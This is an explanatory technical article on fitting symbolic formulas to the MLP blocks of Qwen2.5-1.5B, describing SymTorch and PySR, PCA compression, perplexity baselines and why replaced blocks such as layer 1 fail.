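# Replacing transformer MLP blocks with symbolic formulas: what is kept of a language model's behaviour and what is lost

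## What an MLP block computes and what replacing it with a formula means

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main parts each. Attention moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, also called the feed-forward layer, transforms each token's vector separately. The MLP block usually holds about two thirds of a layer's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

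Researchers replace an MLP block with a symbolic formula by fitting a shorter mathematical expression to what the block computes, then running the model with that expression in the block's place. A person might be able to see from a short enough formula what the block does. The formula might also take less computation to run, which is the only aim of some of this work.

### From a prompt to the next token

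A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the input "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to every other token. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

Each token starts out as a vector from a lookup table. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, uses vectors of 1,536 numbers and has 28 layers. Every attention layer and every MLP block computes a vector of the same length and adds it to a running total for the token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, since it is just the sum of the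 original vector and the outputs of all previous layers. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Because each block only adds its output to the residual stream, a researcher can delete a block or replace it with anything that has the same input and output sizes. The rest of the model will still run, though it may predict less well.

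Write h for the stream at one token after attention has added its part. The MLP step is then

x = norm(h)

h_new = h + MLP(x)

where norm rescales the vector to a standard size. The input to the block, and to any formula that stands in for it, is x. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out that the block has the same weights at every token position but different weights in every layer. Its input includes no other token's vector, so context can affect the block only through what earlier attention layers have already added to h.

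### The ordinary block and the gated one

The older form of the block, found in models such as GPT-2, is

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

The matrix W_in maps x to a longer vector, typically four times as long, whose entries are called neurons. The activation function σ then acts on each neuron separately, and W_out maps the result back to the original length. The simplest choice of σ, ReLU, keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) shows that without σ the two matrices multiply into one and the block reduces to Ax + b. Balogh also counts 8d² + 5d parameters in a block for vectors of length d. Standard attention has about 4d², so the MLP block holds about two thirds of the combined parameters.

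Most current models use a gated form instead, called SwiGLU, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed:

MLP(x) = W_down( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

Here ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), a smooth curve that stays close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. Each neuron now has two sets of input weights, one producing a gate and the other a value, and the neuron's activation is their product. Shazeer trained models of equal size with eight versions of the block, and the SwiGLU model reached a loss of 1.636 on held-out text, against 1.677 for ReLU. He offered no explanation for the result beyond "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that have since adopted SwiGLU.

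Suppose a gated neuron has input x = (1, −2, 0.5), gate weights (0.8, −0.4, 0.8) and up weights (0.5, 0.5, −2). The gate sum is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2 and the up sum is 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1.5. SiLU(2) is 2 × 0.881 = 1.762, so the activation is 1.762 × (−1.5) = −2.64. If the neuron's column in W_down is (0.1, 0, −0.3), the neuron adds (−0.26, 0, 0.79) to the residual stream.

Reversing the sign of every input changes the gate sum to −2 and the up sum to 1.5. SiLU(−2) is −0.238, so the activation is −0.36, whereas a linear function would have given +2.64. A replacement formula has to capture this kind of nonlinearity across thousands of neurons.

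### The block is already a formula

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, give the dimensions of the 1.5B model: vectors of length 1,536, and 8,960 neurons in each MLP block. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) keeps the same architecture. A block has three matrices of 1,536 × 8,960 entries, so it contains

3 × 1,536 × 8,960 = 41,287,680

weights, or about 41.3 million. Attention in this model is unusually lean, with roughly 5.5 million weights per layer, and the MLP block therefore holds about 88% of the layer rather than the usual two thirds. Larger models have far larger blocks. The same count for the 72B model, whose vectors have 8,192 entries and whose blocks have 29,568 neurons, gives 727 million weights per block, and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the number of layers at 80.

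The SwiGLU equation above, with the published weights filled in, is an exact closed-form expression for the block. Each of the 1,536 outputs is a sum of 8,960 terms, and each term contains two weighted sums over all the inputs. Written out in full, the expression for a single output has about 27.5 million constants and would fill about 55,000 pages at 500 constants per page.

Finding a formula for an MLP block is trivial, so researchers ask whether a much shorter one gives nearly the same outputs, and how much error to accept in exchange. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), who fitted equations to blocks of Qwen2.5-1.5B in *SymTorch*, take their standard from physics. Newton's F = ma leaves out drag and relativity, and they count this as a virtue because the extra terms would make the equation harder to read and add little accuracy. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without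 Black-Boxes*, are stricter and want a guarantee, where the physics standard accepts error without a proven bound. They judge how well someone understands a block by how little computation it takes to verify a claim about its behaviour on all inputs, so running the block on every input and recording the answers counts as no understanding.

A short formula may not exist. One reason for doubt is that individual neurons are a poor basis for an explanation. Elhage and colleagues left MLP blocks out of most of their analysis because they had little success finding neurons with a clear meaning. A typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, as a neuron would if it were active on both legal citations and Korean text. The leading explanation, known as superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping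 directions. If that is right, even a compact formula over neurons would have variables that mean different things on different inputs.

The other reason is nonlinearity. Yip and colleagues compare a chain of k linear maps, each an m × m matrix, with the same chain when nonlinear functions separate the maps. The purely linear chain multiplies out into one matrix with m² entries, however long it is. With nonlinear functions in between, the matrices no longer merge, and a full description needs km² numbers. For ten 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, that is ten million numbers instead of one million. A given trained block may still be compressible, since it might make little use of its nonlinearity on real text, but any compression has to come from regularities in what the network learned.

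### Three aims for a surrogate

A surrogate is a simpler function that replaces a block while the rest of the model stays unchanged. Whether a surrogate is good depends on its purpose, and three purposes are easily confused.

The most direct aim of a replacement formula is to predict the block's output, returning a vector close to MLP(x) for an input x. A second aim is to preserve the model's behaviour, so that with the formula in place it assigns about the same probabilities to the next token as before. The third is to be understandable, so that a person can learn something true about the block from the formula, such as what the block will do on an untried input.

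A surrogate that succeeds at one of these may fail at the others. Even if it reproduces 95% of the variation in a block's output, the model may still predict badly if later layers depend heavily on a direction in the missing 5%. Conversely, some blocks contribute little to the model's predictions on a given kind of text. Replacing such a block with a crude surrogate leaves the model's behaviour on that text almost unchanged, even though the surrogate captures little of what the block computes.

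A replacement can preserve a block's behaviour without helping anyone understand it. A single 1,536 × 1,536 matrix is much simpler than a SwiGLU block and may preserve behaviour well, but it contains 2.4 million numbers and no one can read it. A formula with five terms is easier to read, but if each variable is a weighted mixture of all 1,536 entries of x, with no known meaning, the reader learns the shape of the function without learning what its variables represent. Tan and colleagues present their language-model experiment as a way to make models run faster and use less memory. The experiment tests whether behaviour is preserved and bears on understanding only indirectly.

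### Measuring what a surrogate keeps

The usual measure for the first aim is variance explained, written R². It equals 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's summed squared errors to the summed squared deviations of the true outputs from their average. Suppose one output entry takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 6 on four tokens. Their average is 3, so the squared deviations add up to 4 + 1 + 0 + 9 = 14. A surrogate that returns 1, 2, 4 and 5 has squared errors that add up to 2, so its R² is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that always returns the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

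For the second aim, most researchers use perplexity. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, the same as a uniform guess among ten options.

Perplexity figures are easier to judge after conversion back to loss, because how much a given increase in perplexity adds to the loss depends on the baseline. Tan and colleagues measured a perplexity of 10.79 for the intact Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on text from Wikipedia, which corresponds to an average loss of ln 10.79 = 2.379. If a surrogate raised perplexity by one point, to 11.79, the loss would be 2.467, an increase of 0.089 or 3.7%. The same one-point rise from a starting perplexity of 30 would add only 0.033 to the loss.

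No similar number exists for the third aim. The formula's length is a rough substitute, but it doesn't show whether the variables mean anything.

The variables often come from principal component analysis (PCA), because searching over formulas is impractical with 1,536 inputs at once. PCA subtracts the average from a large sample of vectors and finds the direction along which the sample varies most. It then finds the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The researcher keeps the first few directions and describes each vector by its position along them. To get back to a full-length vector, the researcher multiplies each position by its direction and adds the results to the average. Tan and colleagues kept 32 directions for a block's input and 8 for its output, so their formulas turn 32 numbers into 8.

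Compression introduces error separate from any error in the formula. PCA ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, regardless of whether later layers use them. Tan and colleagues' experiment included a condition that isolates this error by compressing the input and output while still running the original block in between.

Each of these scores has to be compared with a baseline. The most common is the skip baseline, in which the block adds nothing and the residual stream passes through unchanged. (Tan and colleagues describe this as replacing the MLP with an identity function, "effectively removing the layer". An identity function there would literally add a copy of x to the stream, but they evidently mean removal.) The mean-output baseline is more demanding. In it, the block always adds its average output, whatever the input. This constant is the shortest possible formula. Its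 R² is 0 by definition, but it can do much better than skipping because later layers were trained with that constant present.

The recovered share puts a surrogate on a scale between removal and the intact block:

recovered share = (skip increase − surrogate increase) / skip increase

where both increases are in perplexity over the intact model. Suppose the intact model has a perplexity of 10, skipping a block raises it to 12, and a surrogate raises it to 10.5. The surrogate avoids 1.5 of the 2 points of damage and recovers 75%. That sounds like a formula that has captured most of the block. But suppose the mean-output baseline gives 10.8. The constant alone then recovers 60%, and only the remaining 15 percentage points come from the formula's response to its input. Tan and colleagues did not include a mean-output condition, so a comparison of their formulas with skipping cannot separate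 the two contributions.

When the damage is large, the recovered share also depends on whether it is computed from perplexity or from loss. If skipping raised perplexity from 10 to 50 and a surrogate raised it to 20, the share would again be 75% from perplexity but 57% from loss.

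## How symbolic regression turns a block into a few equations

Tan and colleagues fitted their formulas with SymTorch, a Python library they wrote for replacing parts of neural networks with equations. It works on any component that turns one list of numbers into another. The user runs sample data through the whole model, and SymTorch records the component's inputs and outputs. For an MLP block, this gives an input vector and an output vector for each token.

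SymTorch then passes the pairs to PySR, a program that searches for formulas. Each formula returns a single number, so a component with eight outputs needs eight searches. After the searches finish, one command replaces the component with the chosen formulas, and another restores the original. The formulas stay fixed after the swap, but the user can keep training the rest of the model.

The procedure never uses the component's weights. It fits the formulas only to recorded input-output pairs, so they are not guaranteed to hold on inputs unlike the recorded ones.

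### How PySR searches

Symbolic regression searches for both the form of an equation and its constants, whereas ordinary regression fits only the constants of a form chosen in advance, such as y = ax + b. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes how PySR does this with an evolutionary algorithm, which varies formulas at random and keeps the better ones.

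PySR stores a formula as a tree. The tree for 2x + 1 has a plus sign at the top, with the number 1 on one branch and a multiplication sign on the other. The multiplication sign branches into 2 and x. By default, a formula's complexity is the number of nodes in its tree, so 2x + 1 has complexity 5. Users can change how much each symbol adds. SymTorch counts sin and exp as 3 each, because under the default count sin(sin x) would have the same complexity as x + 2.

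The search begins with many separate populations of short random formulas. Cranmer's paper lists 40 populations of 1,000 formulas as the default. PySR then repeats the following steps:

1. It draws 12 formulas at random from a population and holds a tournament. The fittest wins with probability 0.9. If it doesn't win, PySR drops it and gives the next fittest the same chance.
2. It copies the winner and mutates the copy, for example by changing a constant, swapping + for ×, or adding or deleting a branch. About 1% of the time it instead takes two winners and exchanges branches between them, an operation called crossover.
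3. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population. Replacing the worst would let an early success take over too quickly.
4. After many tournaments, PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically and tunes their constants with BFGS, a standard method for minimising an error step by step.
5. Some formulas migrate to other populations, and copies of the best ones found so far re-enter the search.

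Without the constant fitting, a formula with the right form but the wrong constants would score poorly and lose its tournaments. For a similar reason, the program rarely simplifies expressions. The expression x·x − x·x equals zero, but simplifying it immediately would prevent the search from reaching x·x − x·y, which is one mutation away.

A formula's fitness depends on its loss (its error on the data) and on a penalty that grows with the number of recent formulas of the same complexity. If many recent formulas have 15 nodes, formulas of that size become less fit, and the search shifts to shorter and longer ones.

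### Choosing one formula

PySR returns a list with the most accurate formula it found at each complexity. This list is called the Pareto front. To choose from it, Tan and colleagues use a score that compares each formula with the next simpler one on the list:

score = ln(previous loss / loss) / (complexity − previous complexity)

The score is high when a small increase in length removes a large share of the error. Here it is for three invented candidates:

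| Formula | Complexity | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | 3 | 0.40 | – |
| 1.9x + 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | ln(4) / 2 = 0.69 |
| 1.9x + 0.5 + 0.1·x·x | 11 | 0.08 | ln(1.25) / 6 = 0.04 |

The second formula has the best score. Its constant added two nodes and cut the loss to a quarter of its previous value, while the squared term added six and cut the remaining loss by only a fifth. The score is relative, so one formula can score best even when every formula on the list is poor.

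In practice PySR's choice also depends on accuracy. SymTorch's *Pruning Demo* trains a small network on noisy data that follow y = 2.5a² − 1.3 sin b and fits formulas to the two outputs of an inner block. For one output, −8.74a² + 3.66b had the highest score, 3.31, but PySR picked −9.18a² + (a + 3.79) sin b, which scored 1.10 and had a fifth of the loss. The demo's choices fit a rule that drops every formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest, then takes the highest-scoring formula left. In the invented example this rule still selects the second formula, because 0.10 is below 1.5 × 0.08. It would have selected the third if that formula's loss had been 0.05.

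The formula in the demo contains both a² and sin b, but it also has a term, a·sin b, that is not in the law that generated the data. PySR fits the formula only to the block's outputs, so the extra term probably reproduces an error in the network.

### The recipe for a language model

According to Tan and colleagues, the cost of a search grows exponentially with the number of inputs and linearly with the number of outputs, so they compressed the inputs and outputs before fitting anything. They ran about 178,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and applied PCA to a block's inputs and, separately, to its outputs. If m_in and m_out are the average input and output, the surrogate is

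z = P (x − m_in)

y_k = f_k(z_1, …, z_32), for k = 1, …, 8

MLP(x) ≈ m_out + Q y

The matrices P and Q contain the PCA directions for the input and the output. PySR searched for the eight functions f_1 to f_8 using a random sample of 6,000 tokens. The formulas could include addition, multiplication, 1/x, sin and exp. Tan and colleagues raised the number of iterations from SymTorch's default of 400 to 5,000. Fitting the 24 formulas for three blocks took seven to eight hours on an Apple M4 Max, or about 20 minutes per formula.

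The surrogate is much smaller than the block. P has 32 × 1,536 = 49,152 entries and Q has 1,536 × 8 = 12,288, for a total of 61,440, or 0.15% of the block's 41.3 million weights. The two averages add 3,072 numbers. The eight formulas would add at most 120 constants, even if all of them had a complexity of 30, the highest in the demo.

Almost all of the surrogate's parameters are therefore in the two projections rather than in the equations. To understand a term such as z_7·sin(z_12), a reader would have to work out from the projections what z_7 and z_12 mean.

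The formulas are also too short to contain many of the block's own neurons. SiLU(g) can be built from the permitted operators as g × 1/(1 + exp(−1 × g)), which has complexity 11 under SymTorch's complexity measure. Multiplying by the second input u, as a gated neuron does, brings it to 13. A formula of complexity 30 therefore has room for at most two of the block's 8,960 neurons, and only if g and u are each a single variable. If the formulas work, the block's combined output must be simpler than its parts, at least on the 8 directions that PCA kept.

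### Force laws from graph networks

The method comes from physics, where it has had clear successes. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) simulated small groups of particles that interact through a known force, and trained a graph network to predict each particle's acceleration. In a graph network, one small neural network takes the properties of two particles and returns a vector, called a message. The graph network adds up the messages that reach each particle, and a second small network turns the sum into an acceleration.

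Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since the forces on a particle add up and their sum determines its acceleration. To predict correctly for any number of neighbours, the second network must be linear in the messages. If each message also has as many components as space has dimensions, that linear map can be inverted, so the messages from the first network must be linear transformations of the true forces, even though the training data contained no forces.

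Cranmer and colleagues then fitted formulas to the messages, using an older search program called Eureqa. For a force that weakens with the square of the distance, one message component came out as

(0.021 Δx − 0.077 Δy) m₂ / r³

where Δx and Δy are displacements between the particles, r is their distance and m₂ is the mass of the particle exerting the force. Because Δx/r only gives a direction, Δx/r³ falls off as 1/r², which is the correct law.

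Success depended on keeping the messages small. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment in two dimensions with four force laws, comparing networks whose messages had 100 components with networks whose messages had two. The two kinds predicted accelerations about equally well on three of the four laws. But PySR recovered the right form for all eight messages from the two-component networks and for only four of the eight it tried from the 100-component networks, even counting formulas with a missing coordinate as right. A network's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether anyone can extract a formula from it.

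The separation into two functions also shrinks the search. Cranmer and colleagues give the example of a law composed of two unknown functions, each with a billion candidate formulas. Searching for both at once means considering 10^18 combinations. If a trained network has already isolated the two functions, searching for them one at a time leaves only two billion candidates.

They also tried the method on a problem with no known answer. Using a simulation of the universe, they trained a graph network to predict how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter from the masses and positions of its neighbours. The formula they extracted had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists had designed by hand. In a second test, they left the densest 20% of clumps out of the training data:

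| | Error on training data | Error on the excluded clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on familiar data but much more accurate on unfamiliar data. Besides being simpler, it had the advantage that Cranmer and colleagues refitted its constants to the simulation data after extracting it.

Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in the Lorenz system, a set of three short equations known for chaotic behaviour. Their network was more accurate on the trajectory it had learned from, but the formulas distilled from it did better across 200 new trajectories. They also trained a network to predict the temperature along a cooling rod from ten data points, with a penalty for violating the heat equation. PySR turned this network into sin(3.144x)·e^(−1.981t). The exact solution is sin(3.142x)·e^(−1.974t).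 In an earlier version, a network trained without the penalty had not yielded the right formula.

All of these problems have a handful of variables, and a physicist can say what each one means. In the force experiments, the researchers supplied Δx, Δy and r, so the search didn't have to discover distance. A short law was also known or likely to exist, and the networks were built or trained in a way that suited it. An MLP block in a language model has none of these advantages. Its 32 compressed variables have no names, and its training doesn't encourage it to keep each function in one place. PCA compresses the input only after training, whereas the graph networks were trained with small messages from the start.

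### Good predictions without Newton's law

Planetary orbits are a test of what happens when a transformer learns a physical system that has a short law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the next position in a sequence. It did this almost perfectly on new systems, with an R² above 0.9999.

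They then trained the model a little further to output the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. PySR fitted formulas to those force predictions, with the two masses and the distance as variables. The formulas therefore describe the retrained model's forces, not its original orbit predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r². PySR returned a different formula for each of five random samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

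The search could find Newton's law. As a control, Vafa and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same PySR procedure recovered the law from its predictions on all five samples. The procedure also failed on a transformer trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses, returning a force proportional to m₁·e^(−r).

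Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal rules that change from sample to sample. The evidence that it did not use Newton's law to predict forces is strong, but the five formulas are weaker evidence of what it used instead. The expression cos(cos(2.19m₁)) always lies between 0.54 and 1, while the true force in these systems varies by many orders of magnitude, so the formula can hardly be a law that the model follows. More likely, the force predictions had no short description in terms of mass and distance, and PySR returned the best of several poor candidates.

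A strange formula fitted to an MLP block would be harder to diagnose. Vafa and colleagues could rule out a failure of the search because they knew the right variables, such as mass and distance, and could give them to a second predictor. Nobody knows the equivalent variables for a block of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

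## Replacing blocks of Qwen2.5-1.5B with equations: what was kept and lost

Tan and colleagues published two versions of their language-model experiment. In both, they compressed a block's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8, used equations to map the compressed input to the compressed output, and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The versions differ in which blocks the equations replaced and how many.

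### Results of the two versions

The first version replaced the MLP blocks of layers 7, 14 and 21, which are evenly spaced through the model's 28 layers (numbered from 0).

| Change to the three blocks | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.62 | – |
| PCA compression, with the original block still running | 13.73 | +3.11 |
| Equations | 13.76 | +3.14 |
| Blocks removed | 17.59 | +6.97 |

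The equations raise perplexity by only 0.03 more than PCA compression alone. Tan and colleagues therefore attribute about 1% of the damage to the equations and the rest to PCA. There was no sign of overfitting, since perplexity rose slightly more on the training text (by 3.63, from 10.74) than on the held-out text. But according to one sentence in the appendix, the equations were fitted on the held-out text. If that is right, the increase on new text is 3.63.

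For the revised version, they fitted equations to all 28 blocks and measured how much each replacement alone degraded the model. They then replaced blocks cumulatively, from least to most damaging, in the order 15, 17, 10, 13, 14, 16, 12, 9, 11, 18. The intact model had a perplexity of 10.79 this time.

| Blocks replaced | Equations | PCA alone | Blocks removed | Speed gain with equations | Memory saved |
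|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.44 | +0.45 | +0.57 | 2.4% | 158 MB (2.7%) |
| 4 | +2.55 | +2.96 | +3.82 | 9.8% | 630 MB (10.7%) |
| 7 | +6.38 | +10.06 | +9.26 | 18.7% | 1,103 MB (18.7%) |
| 10 | +19.72 | +58.73 | +40.82 | 28.8% | 1,575 MB (26.8%) |

The equations always did less damage than removal, which Tan and colleagues take as proof that they capture what the blocks do. The recovered share gives a more modest picture:

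| Blocks replaced | Recovered share, from perplexity | Recovered share, from loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 4 | 33% | 30% |
| 7 | 31% | 25% |
| 10 | 52% | 34% |
| Layers 7, 14 and 21 (first version) | 55% | 49% |

For layer 15, the equations avoided about a fifth of the damage from removing the block. The 52% figure for ten blocks looks better mainly because it is computed from perplexity. Measured in loss, the equations for those ten blocks avoided only a third of the damage.

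Starting with the blocks that matter least makes any surrogate look good in absolute terms. Removing layer 15's block raises perplexity by only 0.57, so a surrogate that adds nothing useful can't do much worse than that. The equations raised it by 0.44, so they lost most of the block's small contribution, although a reader might take that figure to mean they were nearly perfect. Tan and colleagues also ranked the blocks on the same text they used for the final scores, which slightly favours the chosen blocks. The first version avoided this problem because they picked the layers arbitrarily and those blocks mattered more.

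The removal figures are uncertain. The code repository for the first version, astroautomata's *LLM PCA + Symbolic Regression Experiments*, describes the control as "MLP output = MLP input", so the code may have added a copy of x to the residual stream. If the extra copy does more harm than a true removal, the recovered shares above are too high.

### Three sources of error

The surrogate can go wrong in three places. Write T_in(x) for the input after compression to 32 numbers and reconstruction to full length, and T_out for the same operation on the output with 8 numbers. The surrogate's total error, MLP(x) − surrogate(x), is then the sum of

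- output truncation: MLP(x) − T_out(MLP(x))
- input truncation: T_out(MLP(x)) − T_out(MLP(T_in(x)))
- formula error: T_out(MLP(T_in(x))) − surrogate(x)

Output truncation is the part of the block's output outside the 8 directions that PCA kept. Input truncation is the change in the remaining output when the block receives only the compressed input. Formula error is the difference between the outputs of the equations and the original block when both receive only the compressed input. The PCA condition includes both truncations but no formula error, so the experiment shows the combined effect of the truncations but not the effect of each.

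Truncating a block's input can do severe damage even when PCA keeps nearly all the variance. Suppose the input has two entries, a and b, and takes four values equally often: (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The variance is 100 along a and 1 along b. PCA with one direction keeps a, which has 99% of the variance, and discards b.

Now suppose the block computes 3*b*. Its correct outputs are 3, −3, 3 and −3, but after compression *b* is always 0, so the block always returns 0 and its R² is 0. No other function of *a* would do better, because compression turns (10, 1) and (10, −1) into the same input, and the best single output for both is the average of their correct outputs, 3 and −3, which is 0.

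This could happen in a language model whenever a block's output depends strongly on a low-variance direction. Tan and colleagues suggest learning the projections instead, so that training could keep a direction like b.

Tan and colleagues also measured how the damage depends on the number of directions kept. According to astroautomata, they tried 16 to 128 input directions and 8 to 256 output directions, again on layers 7, 14 and 21. With the number of input directions fixed, perplexity fell at first as they kept more output directions, then rose again. If output truncation only discarded information, keeping more of the output should have helped. Tan and colleagues suggest that the extra directions are noisy or poorly conditioned. Based on the decomposition, a more specific explanation is that a block with truncated input may compute the wrong values along those directions, so dropping them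 keeps the errors out of the residual stream.

### Where PCA is the bottleneck and where it isn't

Compression causes most of the damage in most layers. In layers 2 to 26, PCA alone raised perplexity by 0.42 to 1.23, and equations raised it by 0.44 to 1.26. The two increases differ by at most 0.07 in every layer except 13, where the increase with equations was 0.21 smaller. Perplexity rose less with equations than with PCA alone in 14 of the 25 layers.

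The first two layers and the last one are different:

| Layer | PCA alone | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +89.6 | +106.7 |
| 1 | +4.8 | +1,981.7 |
| 2 | +0.89 | +0.88 |
| 15 | +0.45 | +0.44 |
| 27 | +5.9 | +6.3 |

At layer 1, compression did tolerable damage, but the equations raised perplexity to about 1,992, an average loss of 7.60 per token compared with 2.38 for the intact model. This one failed block out of 28 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to predict text, and almost all of the damage came from the formulas. Tan and colleagues never replaced layer 1 in their cumulative tests because it was last in their ranking.

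Compression is a better explanation for layer 0, although the equations added a further 17 points there. The block's input is little more than the current token's embedding plus the output of one attention layer, and 32 directions are probably too few to distinguish the more than 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

Other models also depend heavily on their earliest blocks. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026), a linear fit to the first block of Pythia, an open research model, explained 92% of the variance in the block's output but still raised perplexity by 52. The model in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) has MLP blocks containing units that compute logical operations. Removing those units from layer 0 raised perplexity by about 187, while removing them from any single deeper layer raised it by 1 to 6.

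For the middle layers, the small gap between the two columns is weaker evidence for the equations than it looks. In layer 15, the original block running on compressed input reversed only 20% of the damage caused by removing the block, about the same as the equations. PCA had already destroyed most of the block's contribution, and the equations matched what was left. If the compressed block did little more than return its average output, even a very poor equation could match it. A small gap therefore shows that the equations are good only in layers where the compressed block still reverses most of the damage.

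### Very large activations as a possible cause

Massive activations could explain the failure at layer 1. These are enormous values that early MLP blocks in many language models write into a few entries of the residual stream, for a few tokens that usually include the first one in a passage. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that they appear abruptly in one early layer, where the token's values grow by a factor of several hundred. The MLP block produces most of this growth, and the normalisation step before it sets much of the scale. The values then pass almost unchanged through the middle layers.

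Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how a SwiGLU block produces them, mainly using Llama 2 7B. For the affected tokens, the sums that go into the gate are large and positive, so SiLU(z) is close to z and each neuron simply multiplies two weighted sums of the input. In the neurons responsible, the two sets of weights point in nearly the same direction. The product is then close to a square, and an affected output entry is approximately

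λ (s · x)²

where s is a fixed direction and λ is a very large number. Only inputs that line up with s set it off. All the affected entries share nearly the same s, so they spike together and in nearly fixed ratios.

Those fixed ratios mean the spike lies along a single direction. PCA would very likely keep that direction, because a few enormous values contribute a lot of variance. The original block could then still produce the spike from a compressed input, which would fit with PCA doing only modest damage at layer 1.

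The equations would be harder to fit, because one of the eight formulas would have to return a huge number for the first token of a passage and a small one for almost every other token. Tan and colleagues computed perplexity on chunks of 1,048 tokens. If they recorded the blocks' activations in chunks of the same length, a random sample of 6,000 tokens would contain only about six first tokens.

Suppose the spike is 1,000 times the size of an ordinary output. If a formula returned zero everywhere, those six tokens would contribute about 6,000,000 to its squared error and the other 5,994 would contribute about 6,000. The search would favour formulas that fit the six, even if they fit the rest poorly. An error of 1% of the spike's size would be ten times as large as an ordinary output. If it occurred on most tokens, it would swamp the residual stream, which would be consistent with the very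 high average loss.

This is a hypothesis, and the evidence on where the spikes arise is mixed. Neither group lists Qwen2.5-1.5B. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shi and colleagues place the spikes in layer 4, and Sun and colleagues find them in the MLP blocks of the fourth and fifth layers. These are layers 3 and 4 in Tan and colleagues' numbering, and in the 1.5B model the equations for those layers worked about as well as compression alone. For the hypothesis to hold, the spikes would have to arise earlier in the smaller model. This is possible, since Shi and colleagues list layer 2 for three of their ten models, which is Tan and colleagues' layer 1 if Shi and colleagues count from one.

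The layer where the spikes arise can also differ between closely related models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B, removing what the first MLP block adds to the first token was enough to eliminate the spikes. Shi and colleagues list layer 6 for Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen2-7B, the spikes build up in more than one stage.

The failure may also have a simpler cause, division by a number close to zero. The search could use 1/x, and a formula such as 1/(z_3 − 0.2) produces huge values when z_3 is close to 0.2. If this happened on a few tokens early in a passage, it could worsen the predictions for later tokens through attention. Measuring the size of the block's outputs on first tokens and printing the eight formulas would probably show which explanation is right.

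If large activations are the cause, the search would have failed because its sample contained too few of the tokens that matter, not because the block is too complicated for a short formula. When s lies along one of the 32 PCA directions, λ (s · x)² can be written with a complexity of only 5, for example as 900·z_3·z_3.

The large drop in performance from replacing the MLP at layer 27, the last layer, is harder to connect to the spikes. Sun and colleagues found that late blocks cancel the spikes by writing values of the opposite sign. But in Qwen2.5-7B, which also has 28 layers, the second-to-last layer's MLP and the last layer's attention do this. A simpler explanation is that no later layer can correct layer 27's errors before the model computes its output probabilities.

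### Why damage grows faster than the number of blocks

The individual costs of the ten blocks in the revised version add up to 4.9 points of perplexity. Replacing all ten together cost 19.7. Part of this gap comes from the exponential in the definition of perplexity, but the effect remains in loss:

| Blocks replaced | Sum of separate loss increases | Actual loss increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
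| 4 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.04 | 2.4 |

One reason is that two blocks can add similar information to the residual stream, so that removing either one does little harm but removing both does a lot. The model with logical units in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* shows this effect without any surrogates. Removing the units from every layer at once raised the loss by 5.16, while the increases from removing them one layer at a time add up to about 3.5. Removing an equal number of ordinary neurons from every layer raised the loss by 4.63, so most of the damage is not specific to the logical units.

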